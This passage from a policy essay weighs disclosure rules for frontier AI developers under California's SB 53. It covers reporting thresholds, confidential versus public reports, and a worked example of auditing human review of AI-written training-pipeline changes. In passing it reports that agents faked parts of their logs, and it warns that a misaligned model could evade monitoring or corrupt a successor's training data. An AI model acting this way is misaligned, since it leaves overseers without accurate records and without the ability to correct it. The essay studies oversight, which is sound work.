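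Longer delays can use up much of a developer's lead. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment work and secure the model's weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company with a three-month lead, a six-week delay uses up about half of it, compared with about 1 percent for a day of testing.

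Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic cyber controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, agreed that missing controls were part of the cause, along with models improving faster than the company expected. Publicity could plausibly push developers to adopt such controls, but it is much less likely to make a company wait for months if the company expects its rivals to keep going.

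### Users who can hurt the firm

Customers have little reason to leave a developer over a hazard inside its laboratory. A business that buys a coding assistant gets the same product whether or not the developer supervised the agents that helped train it.

Investors may care more, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so its shareholders can now react to bad news as mine owners' shareholders did. But many incidents involve companies without listed shares. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks companies had disclosed to the US stock-market regulator. It had to leave out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Investors may also learn little from official filings. The study counted an incident as covered if the company had disclosed that type of risk, even if the filing did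 not adequately describe the incident.

Of all the people who use disclosures, skilled employees are probably the ones developers fear most. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes asking recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account and names no example, but it fits the evidence from workplaces, where employers reacted to a neighbour's bad publicity only if workers had some power.

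The people a catastrophe would harm have the least influence. They can't sue under SB 53 and must rely on the state's attorney general, as Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* points out.

### A credible threat of stricter rules

Developers have more reason to expect stricter rules than they did when SB 53 passed. California's government has recommended minimum standards, and Democrats, whose leaders back AI legislation, will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, so the White House could resist a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

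Congress could also reduce the threat by passing a weak law that overrides the states. Amodei argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed.

Factories in Canada responded more to existing rules than to the threat of new ones, which is a reason not to expect much from the threat alone.

### A check on accuracy

Outsiders can't confirm a developer's reports about its internal models without access to those models, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks. They think the developer has only a weak incentive to mislead, because its published framework is a written record that regulators can use against it later.

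A firm can improve its reported figures without reporting anything false. For example, factories reported less waste by reclassifying their recycling, which broke no rule.

Direct access works better. David Rein, of the research group METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also assessed internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable ones. These exercises show that outside checks are practical, but they were voluntary, and the developers could refuse the next one.

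Victims can sometimes check too. Hugging Face detected the July break-in before OpenAI had said anything. But this check works only for incidents in which the model reaches someone outside the company.

### Is disclosure enough?

The best argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows which stricter rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., Carnegie Endowment, November 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to collect the evidence later laws will need. The older cases support this argument. EPA used the toxics inventory to set the baseline for its voluntary 33/50 targets, and years of reformulated food helped campaigners show that a trans fat ban was feasible.

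But the argument depends on the law producing evidence, and so far SB 53 has produced little. State officials thought even the Hugging Face break-in fell outside its reporting rule. Singer and colleagues accept that California should go further than the law. They want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, build up outside evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

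Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that disclosure leaves too much to the developer. SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model it has already released. A company could comply by writing that it does almost nothing about such risks because it considers them unimportant. It can also drop a promise by publishing a new framework that leaves the promise out. ARI also wants federal officials to be able to update the rules and respond to emergencies, since Congress can take years to amend a law.

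The argument is particularly strong for catastrophic risks because a single careless developer may cause a disaster. Suppose five developers each pose a 1 percent chance of catastrophe a year, and disclosure leads four of them to cut it to 0.1 percent. The total risk falls from about 5 percent to about 1.4 percent, an excellent result by the standards of the older laws. But 1 percentage point of the remaining risk comes from the company that did nothing, and only a rule that binds that company can remove it. The FDA faced a milder version of this problem with trans fat and banned the oils.

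The Stanford Law School essay reaches a similar conclusion. Its stronger argument is that SB 53 requires developers to describe their precautions but not to prove that they work. The law also lets a developer release a model that fails the developer's own safety tests, unless its framework rules that out. The essay also argues that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity. This argument is weaker because few laws of any kind solve a whole problem, and the trans fat line on nutrition labels probably did improve packaged food.

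Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that goes well beyond disclosure. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would place outside evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and slow the development of the most advanced models. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, so at least one large developer can accommodate them.

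On the other side, Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that light duties leave room to experiment while the field still lacks agreed standards. More paperwork could also bury a serious warning among routine filings. SB 53 already makes large developers summarise their internal risk assessments every quarter, even if nothing has changed. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence on unread disclosures supports this concern.

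The essay also warns that fixed thresholds go out of date. It says the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles about every 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could match a model at California's threshold with an eighth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model. This is a reason to update the law often, which is difficult if legislators have to do it themselves. The essay accepts that legislators may turn to stronger measures if the filings become a formality.

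Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI have a different concern, regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that his advocacy has brought this accusation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

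Karpf doesn't oppose regulation, and he agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. His objection is therefore a reason to keep companies from writing and enforcing the rules. It supports narrow duties only if no independent body could design broader ones. A rule that benefits a company can still work. Frito-Lay and Monsanto wanted a trans fat label that would reward their own investments, and the label probably helped.

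Disclosure seems a reasonable way to spread inexpensive safety practices, and it can begin before anyone agrees on standards. For a hazard that a single developer could cause, ARI and Amodei's case for adding minimum requirements is stronger than the case for disclosure alone.

### What to change in the rules

Lower reporting thresholds have the best support from the older cases. When EPA cut its threshold for lead to 100 pounds, the number of plants reporting it more than quadrupled. Arnold and Llerena would make developers report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. They would also require reports of events that reveal unexpected abilities or a failure of safeguards, and let an agency adjust the list of reportable events as it learns more. *Deviant Machines* similarly calls for a count of both the cases developers contained and those they failed to contain.

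Arnold and Llerena respond to the concern that wider reporting would burden developers by arguing that only the most severe incidents need a rapid report and that many others could allow more time. If a rapid report would interfere with containing an incident, they suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the incident is over or officials ask for one. OpenAI's voluntary process suggests that fairly short deadlines are realistic. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, although complex cases will take longer. Its first reports, in September 2026, included an incident from the previous October, which shows why deadlines are needed.

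Itemised lists of framework changes would take little work, since the developer already knows what it changed. Zhu found that developers' own accounts failed to identify most material changes clearly. In the older studies, unannounced changes of method made it hard to tell factories' real reductions from false ones, but none of these studies tests whether a list of changes improves conduct. A list can't stop a developer from weakening a promise. It would be more useful if the law also made developers keep earlier versions of the framework online, so that readers could check the list against them.

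Disclosure about internal models would close a larger gap, because California doesn't require a developer to publish a transparency report on a model until the developer releases it. The toxics inventory has a similar gap for gas-fired power stations, which don't have to report. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if their use of them changes significantly. Developers would start by reporting how the models' abilities differ from those of public models, which worrying behaviours they watch for, what safeguards they use, and how much of the work on new models a human expert reviews.

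Publishing some of these facts could make the hazard worse. For example, a company may speed up its own internal research if it learns that a rival has moved much of its computing power to such work. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries of such figures and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

State laws also leave developers free to decide what evidence to keep after an incident. LaRoche notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) that the laws in California, New York and Illinois require incident reports but do not specify what investigation must follow. Developers may have good reason to keep little evidence. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), companies insured against cyberattacks sometimes suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence.

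Bui and Bennear both relied on data that the federal toxics inventory did not require, which shows why records matter. For AI, the most useful records are probably logs of what the agents did. Developers would need to store copies that the agents can't alter, since METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs.

Outside auditing has a mixed record in the older cases. Random tests of food labels in 1994 found that nearly half misstated vitamin content. But San Diego's inspectors gave almost every restaurant they visited an A. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has even more reason to be lenient. Embedded evaluators see more than visiting ones, but they may grow close to the developer's staff. An agency could reduce both problems by assigning the auditors itself and having a second team repeat some of the checks.

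### Public or confidential reports

Confidential reports can contain more detail than public ones. A public description of how a developer monitors its agents would help an attacker, and a misaligned model could use it to avoid detection. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, such as where they use AI in training. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites experience with the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that fear of exposing such secrets can lead to under-reporting. It recommends forms with broad categories instead of free text, so that each category covers enough reports to keep any single company from being identified.

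But confidentiality removes most of the pressure that made disclosure work elsewhere. Private reports did little to improve Wisconsin's worst hospitals. Outside experts also helped to explain the Hugging Face break-in once the facts were public. Arnold and Llerena note that these experts included employees of OpenAI and its competitors. Arnold and Llerena also criticise state laws that stop officials from sharing reports about internal models, because the federal government may be better able to act on those reports.

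A serious drawback of publicity is that a company that must publish its problems may stop looking for them. Suppose a developer could search a month of agent logs for $1 million and expects the search to prevent $6 million of future losses. It gains $5 million by searching if it can keep the findings private, but loses $3 million if it must publish them and expects $8 million of damage to its reputation. A law requiring publication would then give it a financial reason not to search, which would make it less safe.

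No study has measured how often AI developers avoid looking for risks, but they have a clear incentive to do so. Arnold and Llerena describe a form of this incentive that exists even when reports aren't made public. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and no rule sets a minimum for those assessments, it can reduce its duties by doing fewer of them or doing them badly.

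A European aviation regulation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting of safety problems with the removal of identifying details and a "just culture" that avoids punishing people for reporting. This shows that a rule can require people to report problems and still treat them leniently. The approach may be harder to copy in AI because a few companies build the leading models, so readers could often guess which company an anonymous report described.

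Lawmakers could also set a minimum amount of monitoring and publish how much each company does. A developer that stopped searching its logs would then have to explain a low figure. Developers could report their findings to officials in confidence, except for serious incidents and those that affect outsiders.

### A worked example

One figure that Charnock and colleagues propose is the share of changes to a developer's training pipeline that a human expert reviews. The pipeline is the code, data and settings that produce a new model. AI systems now do some of the work on it, and a system that was misaligned or under an attacker's control could insert a flaw or corrupt the data that trains its successor.

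A usable rule would have to define the figure more tightly:

review coverage = AI-written changes that a qualified person approved before use ÷ all AI-written changes used in training a frontier model that quarter

The formula leaves out changes written by people because including them can hide low coverage of AI-written changes. For example, a developer might make 10,000 changes in a quarter. People write 2,000 of them, all of which get a review. AI writes the other 8,000, of which 1,000 get a review. Coverage of all changes is 30 percent, but coverage of AI-written ones is only 12.5 percent.

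Ordinary customers would probably ignore this number, but journalists could rank developers by it, and a researcher with several job offers could ask about it. An investor or insurer might ask why a rival reported 80 percent, and California's officials could compare it with the developer's confidential risk summaries. Some managers might also see the total for the first time, as chief executives did with toxic releases.

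Reviewing every change could be affordable. If a review takes half an hour, the 7,000 missing reviews would take 3,500 hours, or about seven people working 500 hours each in the quarter. If AI wrote ten times as many changes, reviewing them all would take more than 70 additional people, and the developer would have a strong reason to improve the figure some other way.

| What the developer does | Published coverage | What would catch it |
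|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 1,000 of 8,000 = 12.5% | – |
| Combines the 7,000 unreviewed changes into 70 large ones | 1,000 of 1,070 = 93% | An auditor compares the number of changes with the amount of code and data altered |
| Relabels 6,000 unreviewed changes as "research tools" outside the pipeline | 1,000 of 2,000 = 50% | An auditor traces a finished model back to everything used to train it |
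| Has staff put their names on the 7,000 unreviewed changes | 1,000 of 1,000 = 100% | Access logs show which account or model wrote each change |
| Tells reviewers to approve everything without reading it | 8,000 of 8,000 = 100% | An auditor plants known faults and counts how many the reviewers find |

Planting faults is the most informative of these checks because it measures whether the reviews work. The auditor would insert the faults secretly and remove them before they could affect a real model. If faults are spread evenly across changes, the share that review catches is the coverage multiplied by the share of planted faults that reviewers find. The honest developer's reviewers might find 35 of 50 planted faults, so they would catch about 9 percent of all faults in AI-written changes (12.5% × 70%). Reviewers who cover every change but approve almost everything might find 5 of 50, so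 they would catch 10 percent (100% × 10%), which is barely more than the honest developer's reviewers catch with 12.5 percent coverage.

The test also corrects a flaw in the definition. Software may come to review code better than people do, and a developer that relied on it would report low human coverage even if the software caught more faults. A rule that required publication of the percentage of planted faults each developer caught across its whole pipeline would treat both methods equally and let developers choose the cheaper one. Only the auditor and the state should have the list of unreviewed parts, because it would show an attacker, or a misaligned model, where to hide a change.
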